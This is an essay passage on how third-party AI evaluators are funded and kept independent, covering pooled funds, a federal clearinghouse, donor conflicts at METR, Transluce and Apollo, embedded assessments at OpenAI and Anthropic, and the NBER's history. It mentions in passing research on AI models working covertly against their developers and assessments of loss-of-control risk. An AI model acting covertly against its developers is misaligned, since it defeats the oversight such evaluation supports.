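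Donors can make their funding more dependable by giving longer grants, ending them in different years and helping the evaluator build a reserve. An evaluator with five equal donors loses 20% of its budget if one leaves, while an evaluator with a single client can lose everything at once. Donors also tend to leave for reasons unrelated to the findings, so the risk of losing them gives the evaluator little reason to soften a report.

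### A pooled fund

AI companies have far more money than donors, and a pooled fund could draw on that money without letting each company hire its own evaluator. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed such a fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Frontier AI companies would contribute in proportion to their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and donors could contribute too. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set the qualifications for evaluators, then choose and pay them.

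The plan would also make evaluators move to another company after a set period, much as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom do, so that they don't grow dependent on any one company. A protected channel would let them report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie leave transparency rules to later standards, so a company could pay into the fund without knowing how much of a report would become public.

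They suggest a contribution of 0.05%, or one dollar in every 2,000. They put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion each, which gives:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

Koivula and Tlaie consider these sums comparable with what large American companies pay for a financial audit. By September 2026, the leading technology firms were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, according to Rugaber and colleagues, who give no figures for individual companies. Each $100 billion would still yield $50 million, so a total of $200 billion to $600 billion would bring the fund $100 million to $300 million. Even $100 million is well above the $57 million that donors committed to evaluation in 2024.

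These are rough upper estimates, because some of the spending is for data centres that do other work. Under this formula, a developer that rents its computing power would pay almost nothing unless the fund also counted rent, because it has little capital spending of its own. The fund's income would also shrink if companies cut back on construction, even if their models were becoming more dangerous.

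The main weakness is that the companies under test still supply the money. A pool protects an evaluator from one angry developer, but not from developers that share an interest. If a proposed test were likely to embarrass all of them, they would all have a reason to discourage the fund from paying for it. Large contributors would also have more influence than small ones. If a fund had only two members, one at each end of Koivula and Tlaie's range, the larger would supply 84% of the income, and the fund could hardly survive if that member left.

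The design can limit this influence. Companies could commit several years of payments in advance, so that leaving would not affect work already under way. People from outside the industry could hold most of the board seats. Donors could pay for the tests that every contributor dislikes. A compulsory levy would go further, since a company could not respond to a bad report by leaving. Gujarat's audit system since 2015 resembles such a levy, because plants have to pay but cannot choose their auditor.

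### A clearinghouse

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that a US federal body, rather than AI companies, choose the evaluators. They object that AI safety claims rest either on companies' own evaluations or on evaluators that the companies select. That overstates the problem, since anyone can test a released model, as Epoch AI did with o3, but it is closer to the truth for unreleased models.

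The clearinghouse would accredit audit firms against minimum standards and randomly assign one whenever a developer needed an audit. Auditors would depend on the clearinghouse for work, so they would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency among developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. Some of that money would support new audit firms, because random assignment achieves little if only two or three are competent.

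The opt-in fee is a serious weakness, because a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. Political influence is another, and Garcia and Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A central body also concentrates the risk of capture, because anyone who gained control of accreditation could exclude the strictest auditors from every audit.

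Garcia and Singh would address the political problem by having private firms carry out the audits and the government only oversee them. An official who wanted a particular result would have to influence the choice of auditor, and a published method of random assignment would make that difficult. Gujarat's software was designed so that neither auditors nor regulators could decide who audited a particular plant.

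Solving the opt-in problem requires a law, or customers who insist on an accredited audit. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. Until they do, a voluntary clearinghouse could still inform buyers. If most developers accepted an auditor they had not chosen, buyers could ask the others why they refused.

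Assigning auditors fairly does not settle what they should look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public. A clearinghouse that took all its income from developers could assign auditors impartially and still give them a list of questions that suited developers.

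### Public institutes

Taxpayers can fund a government institute to evaluate models, so it does not need a developer's fee. It can also use classified information, for example about cyberattacks, that a charity could not obtain. The US standards agency, NIST, has started to evaluate models on data that their developers have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes.

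A public institute has to please the government that funds it. The American testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is officially an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently became involved in the centre's work, and that its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not show that anyone has changed a finding, but the government controls the centre's budget and also wants people to use AI.

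Public money does not guarantee public results. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised a White House plan to test frontier models because the government would not disclose which companies it covered, what criteria it used or how it reached its conclusions. Even where some results have to stay private, keeping the criteria secret is hard to defend, because outsiders cannot tell whether the test is strict or lenient.

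Governments can give up some of this control without withdrawing their funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that would work for the Commerce Department but could compete with industry for staff. Legislators could also fix its budget for several years and require it to publish its methods. The European think tank interface suggests that the EU's AI Office accredit independent evaluators, and that the office and member states use grants and competitions to help build a market for their work. Several organisations could then contradict an official finding, though they would still depend on the office for accreditation.

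The best argument for public funding is that only governments can combine funding with legal powers. Donors cannot compel a developer to open its systems or delay a release. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution because the state pollution control board could act on them.

### A role for donors in any arrangement

Donors could pay for back-checks regardless of who funds the original evaluations. If a pooled fund spent $50 million a year on evaluations and each back-check cost as much as the evaluation it repeated, checking 20% of the work would cost $10 million a year. Checking 60%, which might be necessary with so few reports, would cost $30 million. Rerunning automated tests on released models would cost much less and wouldn't need the developer's permission. Checking unreleased models would require every developer in the fund to agree in advance to give a second team access.

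Donors could also pay for a trial in which a few developers agree to accept evaluators chosen at random from a qualified list, with a fixed fee and publication terms settled beforehand. A trial with five or six companies could not produce statistics like those from the 473 plants in Gujarat, but it could show whether random assignment is practical when evaluators need weeks of preparation, and how often a second team reaches a different conclusion. In Gujarat, outside money funded the experiment, and the plants paid for the permanent system only after the pollution board had made it a rule.

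## Can evaluators be independent if their donors hold AI wealth?

In the Gujarat experiment, the funders who replaced the plants' payments lost nothing when an auditor reported heavy pollution. But some donors to AI evaluation work for AI companies or have invested in them, so they could lose money if a report is harsh. Evaluators have conflict-of-interest rules that deal with part of this problem.

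### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. The Forum calls it a standard, but the Forum is not a recognised standards body, and the organisations that must follow the rules helped to write them. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to the text. AEF-1 could still become a de facto standard, since Transluce, METR and SecureBio have begun to use it.

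The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes its main rules on independence in a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The company under test must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and fill in a checklist, which includes whether any of the staff involved also work for the company or a direct competitor. It must also disclose any stake that a competitor holds in it.

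AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish and follow policies on conflicts of interest and on disclosing vulnerabilities. The disclosure policy affects when findings can appear. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, Transluce first tells the developer about exploitable security flaws that have a feasible fix. Most bad behaviour by models falls into a separate category, and the policy is meant to keep Transluce free to publish.

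In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for evaluators to work inside their companies, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum asked that no frontier AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it anything that depends on its findings. These conditions are stricter than AEF-1, whose rule on control covers only the company under test and not its competitors.

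The letter also asks that evaluators get the same access as senior employees doing similar work, including private conversations with staff. Evaluators would keep full editorial control. Companies could redact reports for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report.

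More than 100 people initially signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Other signatories run evaluation organisations, so they stand to gain from better access and safer funding, although the ban on other business would also restrict them. The letter does not mention donors' investments. It asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" potential conflicts, which leaves each evaluator to decide whether a donor's shares count as a conflict.

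### Whose gifts to accept

Transluce accepts gifts from people who work at AI companies and discloses how much of its revenue they provide. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave Transluce no revenue that year. By November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

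Under the policy, Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. People cannot evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse or dependant. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it must state whether the developer, its immediate competitors or the employees of any of these companies have given Transluce money. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers.

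These rules should stop a donor from editing a report, but they cannot make the donor give again. Suppose that the Anthropic employees who provide 32% of Transluce's revenue keep all their wealth in Anthropic shares and donate a fixed proportion of it each year. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost Transluce 1.6% of its revenue. If the report upset all of them enough to make them stop giving, Transluce would lose the full 32%. Upsetting these donors is therefore a much bigger threat to Transluce than reducing their wealth.

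The size of the risk to independence depends on the number of donors. The policy commits Transluce to publishing the proportion of its revenue that comes from developers' employees, but not how many people it comes from.

The combined 38% figure may also understate Transluce's dependence on AI wealth. The policy counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave the money. An engineer who left Anthropic in June and donated in July would not count, even if they still held all their shares. The policy also excludes outside investors, and foundations endowed by investors unless the developer's leadership controls the foundation.

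METR has a stricter rule that bars it from accepting donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. Its policy on staff conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman quotes, includes a useful test. Staff write down the full details and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, takes almost the opposite approach to payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. The fee cannot depend on the result. Apollo refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and it recuses staff with a financial interest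 in them. Charging fees makes Apollo less dependent on donors, but it may want further contracts from the organisations it evaluates.

### Where the donors' money comes from

METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees does not, as worded, cover people who have invested in AI companies without working for them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a writer using the name SE Gyges argues that such investors matter a great deal. Gyges says that Coefficient Giving's primary funders are investors in Anthropic, and that Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the research organisation RAND which provided $10 million of METR's recent funding.

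Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits that he can't prove it. METR's donor list includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". Whether or not Gyges is right, his example shows that even a complete list of the organisations that paid METR would not reveal who had funded those organisations. Pooled funds raise the same problem, because their managers choose the recipients and the original donors may be hard to trace.

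Coefficient Giving also has personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. It argues that these ties can provide useful knowledge as well as create conflicts.

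Investors' influence would be easier to judge if they published the size of their stakes. A fall in Anthropic's share price would matter far more to somebody with half their fortune in the company than to somebody with 1%. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for letting donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

He expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have transferred their stakes to charitable vehicles. This is a real improvement because the donor no longer profits personally, but the charity's budget still depends on the share price. If a foundation holds $1 billion of shares in an AI company and gives away 5% of their value each year, a 20% fall in the price cuts its annual giving from $50 million to $40 million.

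More evaluation money may soon depend on share prices, because Anthropic's stock listing makes it easier for its co-founders to sell the equity they have promised to give away. Their promise does not commit them to funding evaluation, and the amount they can give will depend on what their shares are worth when they sell or donate them. METR could not accept their gifts while they worked at Anthropic, but its rule is less clear about founders who have left, or about a foundation that they endowed but did not direct.

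### Shared donors and shared staff

Bak-Coleman's broader complaint is about the whole field. In the first of his two posts, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he maps the links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities associated with effective altruism, and the Forum's members. He concludes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities create or support evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities, and evaluators. He makes exceptions for a few Forum members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

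One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled fund supports METR. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board and used to be its chief operating officer. Dattani was also a founding adviser at Transluce and co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells certificates for AI agents.

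Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell replaced the AI companies, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid their supposedly independent inspectors. The comparison is useful for judging how such funding looks. It is less helpful for estimating how much donors influence results, because an oil company's charity would presumably want to protect the oil business, whereas many AI safety donors believe that AI could be catastrophic. They may have bought shares in a company and also funded its critics, for reasons that seemed consistent to them.

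A map of connections also cannot show that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman would reply that independence includes the public's trust, and METR's own test supports him on this. The test depends on what a reasonable outsider would think, so an evaluator can fail it without having done anything wrong.

Shared donors could influence evaluations even if no donor objected to a report. Donors decide which evaluators to support before those evaluators have found anything, and will naturally choose people who consider the same risks important. Unrestricted grants do not remove this influence. If twelve organisations share donors and former colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve unconnected ones, because they may all have overlooked the same thing.

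### METR as a check on Anthropic

Gyges wrote his essay after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for every frontier AI company to admit embedded evaluators "such as METR". Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and unable to stay if Anthropic wants it to leave.

His evidence of closeness includes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of the people involved. He also points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens (the units in which the companies sell use of their models), which may be worth millions of dollars.

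The tokens are a benefit, but they are less useful to METR than cash because it can use them to test models but not to pay salaries. A developer that wants METR to test its models would also have to cover most of the cost of testing anyway. Tokens for METR's general research and engineering are harder to defend, because losing them would hurt work unrelated to the company. METR could reduce the concern by publishing the value of what each company provides.

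Gyges is right about METR's size, which was about 35 employees when he wrote. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment for which METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Anthropic has thousands of employees, so a team that small can investigate one question thoroughly but cannot supervise everything the company does.

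His strongest objection is about authority, and it has nothing to do with donors. A bank supervisor has the government's legal powers, so the bank cannot ask for someone friendlier, whereas METR has only the rights that Anthropic agrees to give it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that nobody should consider METR's early work on GPT-4 or Claude an audit. Those were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

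### Gaps in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, and he responded with a more specific second post. It describes a hypothetical evaluator who has left an AI company and given his shares to his sister, who runs the company. Their father, whose charity funds the evaluator, has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

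AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts would probably lead an honest evaluator to mention the job offer anyway. Checklists are most useful when people would rather not mention something, or have not realised that it matters. On that view, Bak-Coleman's most serious criticism is that the employment question covers only people working for the company at the time of the evaluation. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

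He gives three real cases. A member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model. Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR, and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention his recent job.

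In the first case, Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR deserves credit for disclosing the job talks, which the checklist's question did not require. But an evaluator who hopes to join a company has an obvious reason to please it, so removing that person from the team would have been safer than disclosing the conflict afterwards.

A permanent ban on former employees would be too strict, because few people outside AI companies know how those companies train and monitor their models. A waiting period would keep most of that expertise available. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", so waiting periods are evidently practical.

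Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not forbid control by a competitor. His example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI has also shown a financial interest in the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down.

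When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could adopt a similar rule, letting someone with ties to a competitor explain a technical point but not write the conclusions.

### The evaluators' defence

The evaluators' best defence is their record of publishing unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) assesses Anthropic's own account of the risks from automating AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

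METR estimated on the same day that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. This estimate is weaker evidence of independence than the finding about the threshold, because it could please investors as well as alarm the public. A company gains little from hearing that it may have missed its own warning.

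Published criticism cannot show what an evaluator decided not to investigate. A comparison like the one between credit rating agencies would be more convincing. If evaluators with AI-linked donors reached milder conclusions about the same models than evaluators without such donors, that would be evidence of bias. But the comparison would be hard to arrange, because few evaluators get to examine the same unreleased model.

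Defenders can also say that the donations are unrestricted. A donor who funds a particular study can influence its scope, while one who funds the whole organisation has to persuade it or stop giving. Disclosure also helps, because without Transluce's policy nobody outside would know that Anthropic employees had provided almost a third of its revenue. But readers must still decide how much to discount a report, and they cannot tell from Transluce's figures whether its findings would have been different with other donors.

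The most practical reply is that other funders are scarce. Evaluating frontier AI requires donors who understand the subject and can support specialist staff for years, and many such donors made their money in technology. Tech Policy Press points out that philanthropy falls short even with these donors included. If Transluce had refused all gifts from AI company employees in 2025, it would have had to replace 38% of its revenue or do much less work.

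METR has raised substantial sums without taking gifts from AI companies' employees, which weakens this reply somewhat. Some of its donors may still have AI investments, however. METR is also unusually well known, and a new organisation testing something less dramatic might not find such donors.

### Dependence on access

Developers also control access to their unreleased models, which gives them power over evaluators that rules about money do not affect. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's risk assessments and marks most of the reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. The reports it marks as having no company involvement include three on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

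Anthropic set out its terms for embedded evaluators in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026). It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

A company can redact much of an evaluator's evidence even when it has no veto. METR's eleven-week assessment had begun in August, before Anthropic announced these terms, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk,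 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions.

Anthropic had more influence over a shorter METR summary about the model Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. METR (2026) discloses at the top of the page that METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This still gave METR less than the full editorial control that the Forum called for in its letter later that month.

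METR staff have defended company reviews of this kind. Commenting on METR's earlier GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone. He considered the review reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. That defence is fair as long as the company and its customers do not later present the report as formal oversight.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements that OpenAI announced in November with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce offer less. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask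 for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Transluce can publish findings only about released models, so the public will not learn what it discovers about the internal one. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and could act on a serious warning that the public never saw. However, the committee belongs to the organisation that oversees OpenAI and is not an outside regulator.

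Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that places six Apollo people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

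Some limits make problems harder to discover. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on OpenAI's approved list, but if an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

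The four agreements allow different degrees of independence. METR can set its own priorities within an assessment of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well be valuable, but the public should not treat it as equivalent to an audit.

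Transluce's agreement also shows how the prospect of future access could influence a report. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be finishing its first report while OpenAI decides how much access to give it next time. Its main protection is the right to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI responded to criticism by cutting access, Transluce could at least disclose that.

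### What the rules cover

Evaluators with AI-linked donors can be independent of any one donor, but the current rules do not make them independent of AI wealth or of the companies they study. The rules guard best against direct control and least against the influence of expected money, jobs and access.

| Tie | Current treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the company under test | AEF-1 forbids it | Mostly removed |
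| Staff with shares in that company | Transluce and Apollo recuse them | Mostly removed at those organisations |
| Gifts from AI company employees | METR refuses them, while Transluce publishes their share of revenue | Removed at METR, disclosed at Transluce |
| A competitor's stake in the evaluator | AEF-1 requires disclosure | Disclosed |
| Free computing | METR and Transluce accept and disclose it | Disclosed, usually without its value |
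| Past jobs and job offers | AEF-1 has a general duty to disclose conflicts but no specific question | Often missed |
| Donors' investments in AI companies | AEF-1 does not require donors to disclose them | Missed |
| Hope of future access | The Forum's letter asks for protection from retaliation | Missed, because companies still decide |

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. AEF-1 could cover jobs, consulting and offers within the past four years. It could also require evaluators to name any donor who provides more than, say, 5% of their revenue, and to trace that money back through intermediaries. Evaluators could then report how much of the donor's wealth is in AI companies in broad bands, such as "under 10%" or "over half", which would give readers the information they need without publishing anyone's full finances.

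Donors could reduce the remaining pressure by committing several years of funding before they know the findings. If an Anthropic shareholder gave an evaluator five years of funding and could not withdraw it, an unflattering report in the second year would not put the next three years' money at risk, though the donor could still decline to renew the grant.

Better donor rules would do little to secure evaluators' access. Fixed terms or outside assignment would make it harder for developers to punish criticism, but only a legal right of access would stop them from shutting evaluators out altogether.

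## Which technical standards did foundations build, and who paid once the grants ended?

An evaluator with five years of funding from a donor still needs someone to pay for the sixth. Three standards from outside AI have lasted long enough to show who pays after the initial funding ends: American national income statistics, the MARC format for library catalogues, and the system that gives websites free encryption certificates. Foundations funded the start of the first two, and technology companies provided most of the initial money for the third.

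### National income statistics

National income is the total that everyone in a country earns in a year. In the 1910s Americans argued fiercely over who received it, but they had few reliable figures. In a 1915 book, the socialist economist Scott Nearing wrote that about half came from work and half from owning property. Nahum Stone, an economist who had translated Karl Marx, reviewed the book for a left-wing magazine. He objected that Nearing had left out the earnings of clerks, farm workers, servants and others, and that the true share from work was about 70%. Malcolm Rorty, a statistician at the telephone company AT&T, had recently testified against a minimum wage at a hearing where Stone spoke in favour of it. Rorty expected a diatribe but found the review objective, and he invited Stone to lunch.

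*The Early History of the NBER* (Fogel, Fogel and colleagues, 2013) recounts how two men agreed to set up an organisation that would establish facts on controversial economic questions, run by people who disagreed about how to act on those facts. The First World War delayed the plan but strengthened the case for it. Edwin Gay, a Harvard economic historian, had to work out which imports the government could restrict to free ships for the army, and found that import records rarely gave a cargo's weight, volume or country of origin. By the end of the war he was running a central statistics bureau for the government. Leading businessmen and social scientists asked President Woodrow Wilson to keep the bureau, but he refused on the grounds that government should not interfere in business, so the founders turned to private money.

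In December 1919 the Commonwealth Fund, a foundation built on an early Standard Oil fortune, agreed "with some skepticism" to a one-year grant of $20,000 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which was incorporated the next month with Gay as its first president. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Economic Research* puts the Commonwealth Fund's contribution at $35,000, which may include a later payment, and also lists $95,000 from the Carnegie Corporation in 1921 and 1922.

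The charter reserved seats on the board for the national associations of economists and statisticians, and for representatives of labour, employers, manufacturing, banking, farming, engineering and the law. Rorty and Stone both became directors, and Stone was chairman by 1945 (Mitchell, 1945, *The National Bureau's First Quarter-Century*). The founders had also planned seats for the Federal Reserve Board and several government departments, but dropped them when the Commonwealth Fund objected that such appointments would be too political. The change may have made the NBER look more independent, but it also meant a donor had helped decide who would judge the findings.

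Every director had to approve a report before the NBER would publish it, and any director could attach a qualification or a dissent. The right to dissent probably made the approval rule workable, since a banker or trade unionist who disliked a finding could approve the report and have an objection printed with it. An AI evaluator could copy this rule at almost no cost, as long as its board included people likely to disagree.

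The NBER also refused to recommend policies. Its board was drawn from rival interests and could hardly have agreed on any, and the Brookings Institution, which did engage with policy, was gaining a reputation for partisanship. The rule suited donors as well. In 1914 the Rockefeller Foundation had shelved a plan for an economics institute and hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, later prime minister of Canada, to study labour conditions. Fogel and colleagues write that his real job was to defend the Rockefeller family's labour policies, and a congressional committee censured both him and the Rockefellers. Beardsley Ruml, who ran a Rockefeller fund that later supported the NBER, avoided a repeat by refusing to fund work on legislation or reform and by not trying to influence findings.

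The line between facts and advice was not always clear. In his first annual report, Wesley Mitchell, the NBER's director of research, concluded that the country's main economic problem was to produce more staple goods and distribute them better. A trade unionist reading the same figures might have named a different problem.

### Two estimates of the same total

For its first study, the NBER had two teams estimate national income for each year from 1909 to 1919 using separate data. Willford King added up what farms, mines, factories, railways, banks and government produced. Oswald Knauth added up what people received, plus the income that businesses and government kept. The two totals should match, because whatever the economy produces becomes somebody's income:

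value of production = personal incomes + income kept by businesses and government

When the teams compared results in June 1921, their figures differed by about 2% on average and by less than 7% in the worst year. This was a stronger test than having one team repeat the other's calculations, because an error in the factory records would not also appear in the tax records. The back-checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors worked on a similar principle.

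The study found that the top 1% of earners received 14% of all income and the top 5% received 26%, and that the war had reduced inequality. The study attracted little public attention, but social scientists received it well, and it did more than anything else to establish the NBER's reputation for thoroughness.

In 1921 Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called a conference on unemployment. Estimates of the number out of work ranged from 2.1 million to 5 million, and the participants settled the matter by a vote. Hoover asked the NBER for a report within six months. Gay accepted on four conditions: the NBER's directors would approve the report first, the NBER could publish its findings separately, the report would deal only with facts, and somebody would cover the cost. Hoover got the Carnegie Corporation to pay $50,000.

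The conditions protected the figures better than they protected how people presented them. Hoover wrote the introduction, and the published study stressed what individual businessmen could do to moderate booms and slumps. Reformers complained that it did not endorse compulsory unemployment insurance, which Hoover opposed. The NBER's rules would have prevented such an endorsement, so in this case its neutrality favoured those who wanted no change.

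A second commission went worse. In 1928 Hoover chaired a committee on recent economic changes, and the NBER wrote its report with $75,000 from Carnegie and another $75,000 from the Rockefeller fund that Ruml ran. The report appeared in 1929 and gave no hint of the coming crash. Critics later called it hurried and blamed the deadline, which was set by Hoover rather than by the funders.

### From the NBER to the Commerce Department

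In the 1920s the federal government kept no national income accounts, apart from a single Federal Trade Commission study in 1926. The Depression prompted the Senate to ask the Commerce Department in June 1932 to estimate national income for 1929 to 1931. The department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the NBER to direct the work. *National Income, 1929–32*, his report to the Senate in January 1934, showed that the income the country produced had roughly halved in three years.

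The department then continued the estimates with its own staff and budget. It published them in the *Survey of Current Business*, a monthly that Hoover had started in 1921 to compile other people's figures. *The Origins of the Survey of Current Business* (Reamer 2020) describes the monthly as the flagship publication, for decades, of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that now produces the national accounts. The first official report came 14 years after the first grant.

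When the department took over the work, Kuznets also lost control of the definition. After it published a full set of accounts in 1947, he argued that they counted too much government spending, including arms spending, as part of the country's final output. The department kept its own method, and most countries now follow international rules that also count such spending. A foundation that hopes a government will adopt its measure should expect the government to change it.

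Taxpayers now pay for the statistics, while the NBER still depends on outside money for research. According to the NBER, more than 1,500 university economists are affiliated with it, many of them working on grants, and it still makes no policy recommendations. It keeps one measuring job, which is to decide, through a committee of its economists, when American recessions begin and end. Government agencies, newspapers and investors use the committee's dates as a de facto standard, though no law gives it the task.

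### Library catalogue records

The Library of Congress, which would eventually pay for the library catalogue standard, was involved from the start. It had sold printed catalogue cards since 1901 so that thousands of libraries did not each have to describe the same book. Computers could save the same work if every library could read the same file.

The Ford Foundation gave $5 million in 1956 to create the Council on Library Resources, an independent body that made grants to solve problems libraries shared. The council paid for a study of automation at the Library of Congress, published in 1963. In December 1965 it granted the library $130,000 to test whether it could send out catalogue records on magnetic tape. Henriette Avram, a computer programmer at the library, directed the trial of machine-readable cataloguing, or MARC.

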